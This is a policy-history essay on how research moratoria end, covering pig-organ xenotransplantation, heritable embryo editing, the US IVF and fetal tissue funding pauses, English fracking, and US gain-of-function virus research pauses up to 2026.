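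According to CDC's guideline, human blood serum normally destroys PERV, but the virus becomes resistant after passing once through human cells. To help a transplant survive, doctors may also remove a patient's antibodies, and researchers alter pigs. Either step might make infection easier, so officials did not know whether results from early patients would predict the risk from later products.

Later evidence has been similar. Denner's *Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses and Xenotransplantation, 2021* reported no transmission of these viruses in trials of pig pancreatic cells in people with diabetes, or in monkeys and apes that had lived for long periods with pig organs.

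In its guidance, FDA asked sponsors not to submit any trial of organs from monkeys or apes until there was "sufficient scientific information" about the risks and a public discussion had taken place. It did not specify how much information would be enough. So a sponsor of a baboon trial, unlike a sponsor of a pig trial, had no list of tasks to complete and could not tell when to apply. This vagueness did patients fairly little harm, because researchers could turn to pigs.

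### Britain's four applications

In January 1997 Stephen Dorrell, the British health secretary, accepted an advisory group's conclusion that human trials of xenotransplantation were not yet acceptable because of gaps in knowledge about physiology, immunology and infection. The Pharma Letter's *New xenotransplantation guidelines adopted in UK* described the decision as an effective ban until a regulator was in place.

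That regulator, the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority, advised ministers on individual applications. It also had to judge whether researchers had met the advisory group's preconditions, according to McLean and Williamson's *The demise of UKXIRA and the regulation of solid-organ xenotransplantation*. BioWorld reported that Dorrell's successor, Frank Dobson, opened the way for applications but said trials would proceed only when the government was "fully satisfied" that the risks were acceptable. Different ministers could reasonably demand very different evidence under that standard.

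The authority approved no applications. In December 1999 a minister told Parliament that it had received one application that met its requirements, which the applicant then dropped, and had told two other applicants to resubmit (Hansard (1999)). According to Jessica Wright's (2006) review of *Xenotransplantation: Law and Ethics*, the authority received four applications between 1998 and 2003 and rejected them mostly for lack of information. By 2001 its annual report had raised the possibility that nobody could ever protect the public from animal viruses (Woolf (2001), *Pig organ transplants 'too risky' for humans*), which left the pause close to a ban.

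The government disbanded the authority on 12 December 2006 and replaced its procedures with guidance that sent proposals to research ethics committees and, in some cases, the medicines regulator. Britain had still not had a trial. Beyleveld, Finnegan and Pattinson, in *The Regulation of Hybrids and Chimeras in the UK*, expected regulators to refuse licences until the risks had fallen substantially, and asked how anyone could assess those risks if no trials were allowed. Opponents of small geoengineering experiments had created the same circular problem.

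The loose condition explains only part of Britain's standstill. Organ rejection held the field back everywhere, and American companies did not begin formal trials of whole pig organs until 2025. The clearest difference was that American patients could receive cell treatments in trials while British patients could not. Some activity also continued in places with weaker rules. Wright mentions a Mexican centre that offered insulin-producing pig cells to people with diabetes, and a 2003 survey in which a fifth of countries required no specific authorisation for xenotransplantation.

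### Pig organs in 2026

For whole organs, regulators also had to decide when animal results were good enough to try the operation in people. By the late 1990s, many countries wanted transplants of pig organs into other primates to show a "reasonable expectation for success". *Revolutionizing medicine*, a review of liver xenotransplantation, reports that in December 2000 an international board set the threshold at 60% of the animals surviving in good health for at least three months. More recent proposals would require over six months. A numerical threshold gives researchers a clear target, even if experts still disagree about what the number should be.

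Gene editing eventually made longer survival possible. HCPLive's *FDA clears first xenotransplant trial gene edited kidneys* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the FDA cleared the first trial of kidneys from gene-edited pigs. United Therapeutics, which runs the trial, built several small conditional pauses into the design. Its *Development Engine Addressing Unmet Needs* describes a 12-week wait between the first and second transplants, then a review by an independent committee once six patients have reached 12 weeks. If the results are good, the trial can grow to 50 people. The company announced the first transplant in November 2025.

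The FDA cleared a similar trial of pig hearts in May 2026. United Therapeutics must give the agency at least 12 weeks of data from the first patient before it treats a second (United Therapeutics, 2026). In both trials, doctors will monitor patients for animal infections for the rest of their lives. Outside these trials, Tim Andrews lived for a record 271 days with a pig kidney before receiving a human one (Kuta, 2026, *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*).

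Britain is now preparing to return to xenotransplantation. A government advisory group, ISOU (2025), confirmed that nobody had performed a xenotransplant in the country and recommended restoring the 2006 guidance, with the medicines regulator in charge. It also asked that transplants come only from pigs with fully characterised PERVs. Breeders can now use gene editing to produce pigs in which all these viruses are inactivated, which nobody could do in 1997. Ministers accepted the recommendations, according to Ravanan (2026), who expects that British patients may be able to join trials within a few years.

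### Consensus about edited embryos

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made editing human embryos practical from about 2012. A change made in an embryo can pass to all the descendants of the person it becomes. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington on how to govern gene editing. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, chaired the organising committee.

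The committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, eggs or sperm until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It also wanted regulators to oversee any use and asked for regular reviews of the question.

Safety was hard to establish, but biologists could say what they needed to know, including how often gene editing cut DNA in the wrong place and whether every cell in the embryo carried the same edit. In 2020 an international commission turned these concerns into a more precise standard. It opposed any pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make exact changes without unwanted ones, and it recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected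 child.

Nobody did the same for consensus. The summit's committee did not say whether it meant consensus within one country or across the world, how much disagreement was tolerable, or who would measure it. Polls could not settle the matter, because supporters and opponents could cite the same survey. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, about seven in ten approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but about two-thirds said that testing the method on human embryos would take medical technology too far.

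In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, one of the summit's hosts, said that trials could be acceptable under strict criteria. These included continuing public participation but no longer required broad consensus. The condition had loosened within two years, although nobody had declared it met.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection from the father, and the edits were uneven and untested. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. By several accounts He had taken the 2017 report as permission, which is a reason to avoid vague wording. But the experiment did not meet the safety condition on any reasonable reading, and it broke existing Chinese guidelines, so a clearer definition of consensus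 would probably not have stopped it.

In March 2019, the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a government could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, allowed about two years for international discussion, justified the decision openly and established that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal kept the word "consensus" but left each government to judge whether it had been reached.

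Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, did not sign the proposal. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought offered no path to responsible use. Others doubted that a voluntary promise between governments would restrain a scientist willing to break national rules. Both objections have some force, although the proposal did include a path. But no group of governments adopted it, so the five-year moratorium never formally began.

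In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, its American counterpart and an industry alliance proposed a longer halt of ten years, mainly because they thought the tools were unsafe and would remain so for some time. Ten years might be a sensible estimate of how long the research will take, but the methods could be ready sooner or still be unsafe in 2035. People who object to any inherited change want a permanent ban. The three groups also had an interest in a halt, since their members develop treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, and a scandal over embryos could damage that field too.

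As of 2026, no international body has the authority to declare the 2015 conditions met, and most of the restraint comes from national laws. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none expressly allowed them. Since late 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's yearly funding that stops the agency from considering any application for such a trial. An American researcher with excellent safety data would therefore have nobody to submit it to. By contrast, the sponsor of a pig trial on hold can demand an answer within 30 days. Companies have begun to invest in the research anyway. Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

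### The case for leaving a condition open

Supporters of open conditions can fairly say that some questions are not technical. Better data on stray cuts cannot settle whether parents should make permanent choices for their descendants. If the summit had asked only for safety, it would have left the decision to the scientists best placed to measure safety. The main complaint about Asilomar was also that it left the decision to scientists. Bach argued similarly that a patient who receives pig tissue cannot consent for the neighbours.

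A precise test can also miss an important danger. A test for PERV, like a reliability test for an AI system, covers only what its designers thought to look for. *Virus Safety of Xenotransplantation* (Denner, 2022) lists several other pig viruses that need screening, including porcine cytomegalovirus. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave David Bennett a gene-edited pig heart, and he died two months later. Doctors found that the heart had carried porcine cytomegalovirus, which screening of the pig had missed. The virus may have contributed to the heart's failure, though they found no sign that it had infected Bennett's own cells.

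This is a good reason not to rely on one test, but a weak reason to leave the condition vague. The later American guideline went beyond the PERV requirements and called for closed herds, regular screening of animals and the storage of records and samples for 50 years, so that investigators could trace an infection that nobody had predicted. The FDA could update these requirements as it learned more, and sponsors could still see what they had to do.

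Disputes over values are harder because no experiment can settle them, but governments can still make the procedure for deciding exact. Britain did so with mitochondrial donation, a technique that replaces faulty DNA in an embryo's energy-producing structures. Girls born through the technique can pass the change on to their children. The fertility regulator consulted the public and convened repeated scientific reviews, and in February 2015 the House of Commons voted to allow the technique by 382 to 128. There was no strong consensus, but Parliament had the authority to decide. Clinics then had to apply to the regulator for permission to treat each patient.

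## Does a finished review bind those who promised to wait for it?

British clinics could apply to use mitochondrial donation because Parliament voted to allow it after receiving the scientific reviews. Officials do not always make such a decision once a review is finished. In two American cases and one English case, reviewers completed the work that a pause depended on, but the pause then continued or ended for reasons that had little to do with their findings.

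### The board that nobody replaced

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and sperm outside the body. In August 1975 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare adopted a rule that it would not fund any IVF research proposal until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. The department did not convene a board until 1978, so for more than two years nobody could meet the condition. Among those waiting was Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University, who wanted to study whether IVF damaged the chromosomes of embryos. NIH's scientific reviewers had approved his proposal in 1977.

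The Ethics Advisory Board delivered its conclusions on 4 May 1979 in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The board held that a human embryo deserves "profound respect" but does not necessarily have the full legal and moral rights of a person, and on that basis it found research acceptable on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. Time reported in *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* that the situation was "about to change".

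The 1975 rule did not change for 14 years. The board could only advise the secretary of the department, who had to decide whether to accept its advice. Thousands of members of the public wrote in, most of them opposed. The secretary, Joseph Califano, left office that summer, and none of his successors formally accepted or rejected the board's conclusions. In 1980 officials let the board's charter lapse, though the rule stayed in force. Congress had recently created a presidential commission on medical ethics, but it had no power to review grant proposals.

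Every IVF proposal therefore needed the approval of a body that did not exist. NIH could not fund the research, however good the proposal, and no official had to refuse an application or defend a refusal. To end this de facto moratorium, somebody had to appoint a new board or repeal the rule. Doing nothing was much easier, because either step would have reopened the argument about abortion and the status of embryos. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving the grant. The department published a draft charter for a new board in 1988 but never appointed one, and Congress cancelled the requirement in June 1993.

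The biologist Clifford Grobstein complained in The Scientist's *Research on the Unborn* that confused public policy was hampering research, even though the board had offered to consider particular cases. IVF treatment went ahead without federal money. A private clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, produced the first American IVF baby in December 1981, and the country had more than 100 IVF programmes by the end of the decade. The rule held back publicly funded research into the safety of IVF while clinics sold the treatment to patients, which is nearly the opposite of a safety review's purpose.

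### Eighteen votes to three

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. In the 1980s some researchers hoped to replace these cells with tissue from aborted fetuses, and NIH scientists asked for permission to try this on a patient. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, withheld approval and paused federal funding for all such transplants into people. According to NIH's *Report to Congress*, the pause would last while outside experts considered the scientific, legal and ethical issues.

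Windom sent ten questions to the 21-member Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel, including whether the research would encourage women to have abortions and whether scientists had done enough animal studies. The panel's chairman, the retired judge Arlin Adams, opposed abortion. In December 1988 the panel concluded by 18 votes to three that federal funding was "acceptable public policy" under certain guidelines. Fletcher, in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*, counts twelve guidelines, all intended to prevent abuses.

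Because abortion was legal, and women who chose it would do so whether or not anyone used the tissue, the panel asked whether rules could keep a woman's decision to end a pregnancy separate from her decision to donate. The majority did not try to settle whether abortion was wrong. Under the panel's guidelines, doctors would raise donation only after a woman had decided on an abortion, nobody could pay for the tissue, and she could not choose who received it. Childress, in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*, analyses how a majority reached this position despite conflicting principles. The wording about public policy helped because members who thought abortion immoral could still vote for it.

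The dissenters doubted that the separation would hold. They argued that researchers who relied on a steady supply of tissue would become complicit in abortion, and that the thought of helping a sick person might persuade an undecided woman to have one. The panel had no evidence that this had happened in decades of other research with fetal tissue, but could not rule it out for a treatment that did not yet exist.

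The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Use of Fetal Tissue* (1988) reported that the 26-member committee advising NIH's director then reviewed the panel's work and unanimously endorsed its conclusion, although some members made clear that they considered abortion immoral.

In November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary under the new president, George H. W. Bush, rejected the panel's advice and extended the moratorium indefinitely. He reasoned that federal funding would probably lead to more abortions. Tauer, in *Human Fetal Tissue*, also traces the extension to the link between the research and elective abortion. The panel had considered the same risk and judged that its guidelines adequately addressed it. Sullivan disagreed with that judgment, but he had not found a flaw in the science or a gap in the panel's work.

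The scope of the pause makes this reasoning harder to accept. *Fetal Tissue Transplantation Policy in the United States* points out that researchers could still transplant the same tissue into animals and women could still donate it for other purposes. If the chance to help medicine tempts women to have abortions, those uses should have tempted them too. The government could plausibly have answered that the hope of curing a person with Parkinson's is a much stronger draw than the hope of helping a laboratory study, but it had no evidence for this.

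The White House also seems to have made up its mind before the panel finished. Christianity Today's *Medical Ethics* reported that, between the panel's preliminary conclusion and its final report, the White House was urging the previous health secretary, Otis Bowen, to develop new restrictions on fetal research and transplants.

Congress voted in 1992 to end the moratorium, but Bush vetoed the bill. Bill Clinton lifted it in January 1993, as Time's *Reagan halts research on fetal tissue transplants* (2012) recounts. The scientific and ethical case had changed little since 1988, but there was a new president. Congress wrote the new policy into the same 1993 law that ended the IVF requirement.

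NIH then paid for two trials that compared transplants with sham surgery, in which surgeons drilled into the patient's skull but implanted nothing. Curt Freed and colleagues published the first, with 40 patients, in 2001. After a year, patients who had received tissue rated themselves no more improved than the others did. Recipients aged 60 or under did better on a standard test of movement, but older recipients did not. About 15% of recipients later developed uncontrolled movements that continued even after doctors reduced or stopped their medication. Warren Olanow and colleagues published the second, with 34 patients, in 2003. They found no significant overall benefit after two years, and more than half of the recipients had developed similar movements.

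These results do not vindicate Sullivan, who had never argued that the treatment would fail, but they do show the harm the moratorium did. Freed's team had performed its first transplant in November 1988 with private money, and surgeons in Sweden and elsewhere were also operating. Small studies without a comparison group kept hopes high, while the controlled trials that exposed the side effects had to wait for federal funding. Without the moratorium, patients might have learned several years sooner that the operation was disappointing.

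### Thirty-five days without a moratorium

Fracking pumps fluid into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. If the fluid disturbs a fault already under stress, it can cause an earthquake. In August 2019 the company Cuadrilla set off a magnitude 2.9 tremor at Preston New Road in Lancashire, the largest that fracking had caused in Britain. Several thousand people felt it and several hundred reported damage to their homes, according to the news site Drill or Drop (2019). The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, suspended the work within hours.

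On 2 November 2019 the UK government announced a moratorium on fracking in England. The announcement, *Government ends support for fracking*, cited the regulator's conclusion that existing technology could not accurately predict the probability of tremors. The moratorium would last until "compelling new evidence" showed that fracking could be safe.

Ministers did not say how much evidence would be compelling or who would judge it, and the wording of the condition kept changing. The Conservative manifesto for the December 2019 election promised not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely", a standard that earthquake science could probably never meet. In April 2022, the UK government's *Scientific review of shale gas launched* (2022) said fracking had to be safe and sustainable, with minimal disturbance to people nearby.

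That month, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices, the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, commissioned a review from the British Geological Survey (BGS), the national geology institute. In *Shale fracturing review letter to BGS*, Kwarteng (2022) asked for a short report within three months and wrote that "we must be led by the science". The BGS based its review on published research and regulators' work since 2019, without drilling test wells or monitoring new tremors. Companies had fracked only three shale wells in Britain, and the moratorium stopped them from fracking more, so there was little new British data. Britain's refusal to allow pig transplants had created the same circular problem.

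The British Geological Survey delivered its review, which answered six questions from the government, on 5 July 2022 (*Scientific report published*). The review concluded that forecasting fracking earthquakes "remains a scientific challenge" and that significant gaps in knowledge remained. Smith and Forrest (2022), in *Fracking ban to be lifted*, reported from a leaked copy that the review contained little evidence of progress in predicting or reducing the risk. The condition was not met under any of the government's three wordings.

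Liz Truss, who had backed fracking during her campaign to lead the Conservative Party, became prime minister on 6 September and announced within days that she would lift the moratorium. The government had received the review two months earlier but had not published it. It published the review on 22 September, and the new business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, formally ended the pause the same day.

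The ministry argued that companies had to drill to collect the missing data. Its statement, quoted in Durham University's *Shock waves at UK government decision to allow fracking*, also promised that drilling would take place only with local support. The industry's trade body, UKOOG (2022), made the same argument for drilling and noted that BGS itself wanted more British data. LSE's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium on fracking* accepted that there were good economic and environmental reasons to prefer domestic gas to imported liquefied gas, provided that companies could extract it safely. But it found nothing conclusive in the review to rule out the damaging earthquakes that had led to the moratorium.

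The problem was circular, and the ministry was right that somebody would have to frack a well to learn how British shale behaves. But this argument justifies a few closely monitored test wells, with the moratorium in place everywhere else, rather than ending the moratorium across England before anyone has the data.

The decision to lift the moratorium lasted five weeks. On 19 October Truss's government ordered Conservative MPs to vote against a Labour motion on banning fracking and won, but the vote was chaotic and Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament on 26 October that he stood by the 2019 manifesto, according to Drill or Drop's *Fracking moratorium back* (2022). The business secretary, Grant Shapps, restored the moratorium the following day. No company had resumed fracking in the meantime.

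Shapps brought back the old presumption against any new fracking consent until "compelling new evidence" addressed the concerns about earthquakes. He promised to be "led by the evidence" on the risk to local communities (Shapps, 2022, *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*). In a letter to MPs, he gave a second reason, that the new administration had listened to what they said about their constituents' views (Shapps, 2022, *Dear Colleague Shale Gas*).

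Ministers therefore had the same review when they lifted the moratorium in September and when they restored it in October. The October decision fits the findings better, but the findings probably did not cause it, because the politics had changed in those five weeks while the geology had stayed the same.

### English fracking law in 2026

The moratorium has now outlasted another change of government. In June, Whitehead (2026) confirmed in *Fracking*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that it still applies to companies that already hold licences. The Labour government wants a ban and is pursuing it by issuing no new oil and gas exploration licences, including any that companies could use for fracking. On 4 November 2026 it introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which is meant to put this into law. The Bill reached its second reading, the first full debate in the House of Commons,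 on 2 December.

Existing licences remain the weak point. *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (Drill or Drop, 2025) reported that the government planned to leave them in place under the moratorium. The moratorium is a ministerial policy on granting consents, and a minister can end it with a written statement, as Rees-Mogg did in 2022.

The pause also covers less than many residents think. It applies only when a company injects more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. Below those limits, companies can still crack rock with high-pressure fluid, in a procedure called a proppant squeeze. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) lists two sites in Yorkshire and one in Lincolnshire where operators want to do this. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told MPs in September that there was no clear evidence that such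 work causes tremors people can feel. Alison Hume, the Labour MP whose constituency includes one of the sites, said there was strong evidence that the risks were the same. The Liberal Democrat Claire Young asked the government to define fracking by its purpose and effects.

McCluskey may be right about the tremors, since smaller volumes of fluid usually disturb less rock. But ministers imposed the moratorium because of earthquakes, and its scope depends on the volume of fluid used. A limit on the size of tremors, or a requirement to show that a particular site is unlikely to produce them, would match the reason for the pause much better.

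### When officials may overrule their advisers

In all three cases the reviewers could finish their work but could not end the pause. Officials had promised only to wait for advice, which left open what they would do once they had it. The American pauses on dangerous virus research also relied on advisory reviews.

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to ministers after a review. Experts can estimate how likely an earthquake is, but they have no special authority to decide how many cracked ceilings a country should accept for a more secure gas supply. Ministers have a better claim to make that choice because voters can remove them. A review also covers only the questions that officials thought to ask, and circumstances can change while the reviewers work. Ministers set the 2019 condition before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for example. If a review bound the government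 automatically, whoever wrote its terms of reference would in effect make the decision.

This defence works when officials openly say that they are dropping the condition and explain what outweighed it. Rees-Mogg came fairly close to this when he told Parliament that accepting more risk and disturbance appeared to be in the national interest, given the need for secure energy supplies. Many Conservative MPs disagreed with that judgement, but they knew what it was. The judgement was hard to reconcile with Kwarteng's promise five months earlier to be led by the science, and the government would have been more candid to say that it no longer meant to keep that promise.

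The defence fails when no finding could have changed the outcome. In practice, this pause could end only under a different president. Sullivan's objection concerned one of the questions that the department had put to the panel, and he rejected the panel's answer without new evidence. A government that regards abortion as the taking of a life may reasonably refuse to risk even a small increase in abortions. But it could have taken that position in March 1988, and then it would have had no reason to ask whether the animal studies were sufficient or to make researchers wait for a verdict.

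This argument does not arise in the IVF case, because no secretary gave a reason for ignoring the board. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had weighed the advice and rejected it or had just wanted to avoid the subject.

Congress tried to close the gap in 1993, in the law that ended the IVF requirement. The health secretary must now convene an ethics board before refusing, on ethical grounds, to fund research that has passed scientific review. Even then, the secretary may refuse only if a majority of the board recommends it or the secretary finds the board's advice arbitrary. So for this kind of research, a finished review now largely binds the secretary who asked for it.

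But the secretary still appoints the board. In 2020 the Trump administration convened one to examine 14 proposals that used fetal tissue and had already passed scientific review. Many of the 15 members were known opponents of abortion or fetal tissue research, and the board advised against funding 13 of the proposals. The Biden administration dropped the extra review in April 2021.

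## Why have three pauses on dangerous virus research not settled the question?

American officials paused funding for some virus research in 2014, commissioned reviews, and waited for them. They then adopted a policy that largely followed the reviewers' advice, unlike the health secretaries who set aside advice on IVF and fetal tissue. Yet in 2025 the government again suspended similar research, this time on a larger scale.

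The dispute began in late 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person.

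### The researchers' own pause

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the studies without certain details. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend publishing a revised version of one paper in full, and 12 to six to recommend publishing the other. The board could not enforce its advice, and the government had no general policy on experiments that might create a pandemic virus.

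In January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop for 60 days any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" arising from the work, but they set no test for restarting it. They extended the pause by almost eight months. Then Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre, another leading flu researcher, called for the work to resume, saying the pause's conditions had been "met in some countries" and nearly met in others.

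The signatories ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began. They wrote that they had wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and its safety measures, and to let governments review their rules. The World Health Organization had since issued laboratory safety recommendations, and authorities in several countries had decided how the work could proceed. The United States had not, so the signatories asked researchers there, and those abroad who relied on US funding, to keep waiting.

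The signatories deserve credit for that request, since it made each restart depend on a government's decision. But they had spelled out most of these conditions only when they declared them met, and, as at Asilomar, some of the people who judged whether work could resume wanted to do that work themselves.

NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of the American rules at a workshop in December 2012. The government released the final framework on 21 February 2013, a month after the pause ended, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. It covered projects expected to produce H5N1 viruses that spread through the air among mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, could fund such a project only if it met seven criteria:

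- The virus could arise through natural evolution.
- The research addressed a question of high importance to public health.
- No safer method could feasibly answer the question.
- The laboratory could manage the risk of accidents.
- The laboratory could manage the risk of theft and misuse.
- The researchers expected to share their results widely.
- The type of funding allowed proper oversight.

Officials above the funding agency reviewed each proposal and could veto it. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Gerald Epstein of RAND, a research institute, considers the first criterion, whether the virus could arise in nature, the most important. If a virus is very unlikely to arise in nature, research on how to fight it has little value, and the most likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it.

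### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 the government's leading biological laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been killed, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of the accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus, but they made it harder to trust that the best laboratories would never let one escape.

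Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely. They added that research often has unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

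The White House announced on 17 October 2014 that it would pause funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research until the government adopted a new policy. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told The New York Times in 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exemptions suggest that the original wording covered a good deal of work that officials did not want to stop.

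The promised work took a little over three years. The US National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016, and Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016. Gryphon could compare the danger of an enhanced virus with that of its natural relatives, but data on laboratory accidents were too poor for it to estimate how often a virus would escape. It mostly described the benefits without quantifying them.

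The advisory board reported in May 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra review. It defined that part by the likely result rather than by a list of viruses. A project needed review if researchers could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board kept most of the 2013 criteria and added requirements that the potential benefits justify the risks and that the work be ethical.

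On 9 January 2017, eleven days before a new president took office, the White House published guidance based closely on the board's report. Each department had to write its own review procedure, which would end the pause for that department. HHS published its procedure in December 2017, ending the pause for NIH. No other department ever wrote one, so in principle the 2014 pause continued for the rest of the government.

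The pause ended properly by the condition that officials had set in 2014. They had done the work they promised, in the right order, and the policy reflected it. But two changes weakened the board's advice. The board had expected vaccine development and disease surveillance to rarely need review, but the White House exempted them. The White House also wanted projects to satisfy every principle, while HHS wrote that its reviewers would "consider" them. Epstein notes that nobody knows whether this wording affected any decision.

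The larger weakness was that almost any new policy would have met the condition for ending the pause. Nobody had to show that the new reviews would catch the experiments that had caused the alarm.

### Four projects in seven years

HHS reviewed only four projects under the new procedure between 2017 and early 2025. Two were left over from the pause, and HHS approved both with changes to increase their benefits and reduce their risks. It funded only the less risky parts of the third, submitted in 2019, and in 2024 it turned down the fourth, which consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens. By Collins's figures, there were nine other paused projects that NIH neither exempted nor sent for review. The researchers may have dropped or altered them, or NIH may have decided that the narrower definition no longer covered them.

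Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety staff at American research institutions, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institution conducted research that might create such pathogens. Even if several of them work at the same place, either many staff misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

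Covid-19 made the debate over this research a political dispute. During the 2014 pause, NIH began funding research on altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Officials decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 procedure covered the grant, but they required the institute to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH has since explained that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. No definitive evidence shows whether the pandemic began with infected animals or in a laboratory.

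At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Paul used the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required HHS review. Epstein concludes that NIH was within its rights because the policy left so much to judgement.

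Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, called for a reset of oversight policy. The advisory board was reviewing the rules at the same time, and it proposed that they cover pathogens that spread widely but kill few of the people they infect, as Covid had (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In December 2022 Congress directed the White House science office to write a single policy for the whole government.

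The science office published that policy in May 2024. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it removed the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. Epstein mainly objects that it dropped the requirement that a virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. He fears that researchers could now justify almost any risk by pointing to the knowledge they might gain. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu studies, gave the policy an A minus but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the projects it reviewed (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

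### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for it to be revised or replaced within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete.

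The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the Biden administration of allowing such research with too little oversight. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), added that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade review. The low number of reviews is consistent with that charge but does not prove bad faith, because a researcher could honestly read the 2017 definition as excluding a project.

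Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting new proposals for research that met the order's definition. On 18 June it gave institutions until the end of the month to search their existing grants for such work (Elliott, 2025). Officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

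The replacement policy was due by 2 September 2025. It is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, and the government released it on 28 July. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

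- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it hardier or more transmissible
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The prohibition extends to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which some scientists fear could evade immune systems.

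Research with only the potential to produce such a result may be funded once an independent review body confirms that it falls outside the prohibited category. The policy therefore turned part of the pause into a ban and left the rest conditional. Under the 2025 order, the suspension was to last "at least" until the new policy was complete. The completed policy extended it until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body.

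The new condition is easier to check than the old one. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant-holders, commits NIH to lifting the suspension as soon as the guidance and the review body exist. With deadlines counted from 20 July, the review body was due by 18 October and guidance for research institutions by 17 November. Departments have until 16 January 2027 to issue their own guidance.

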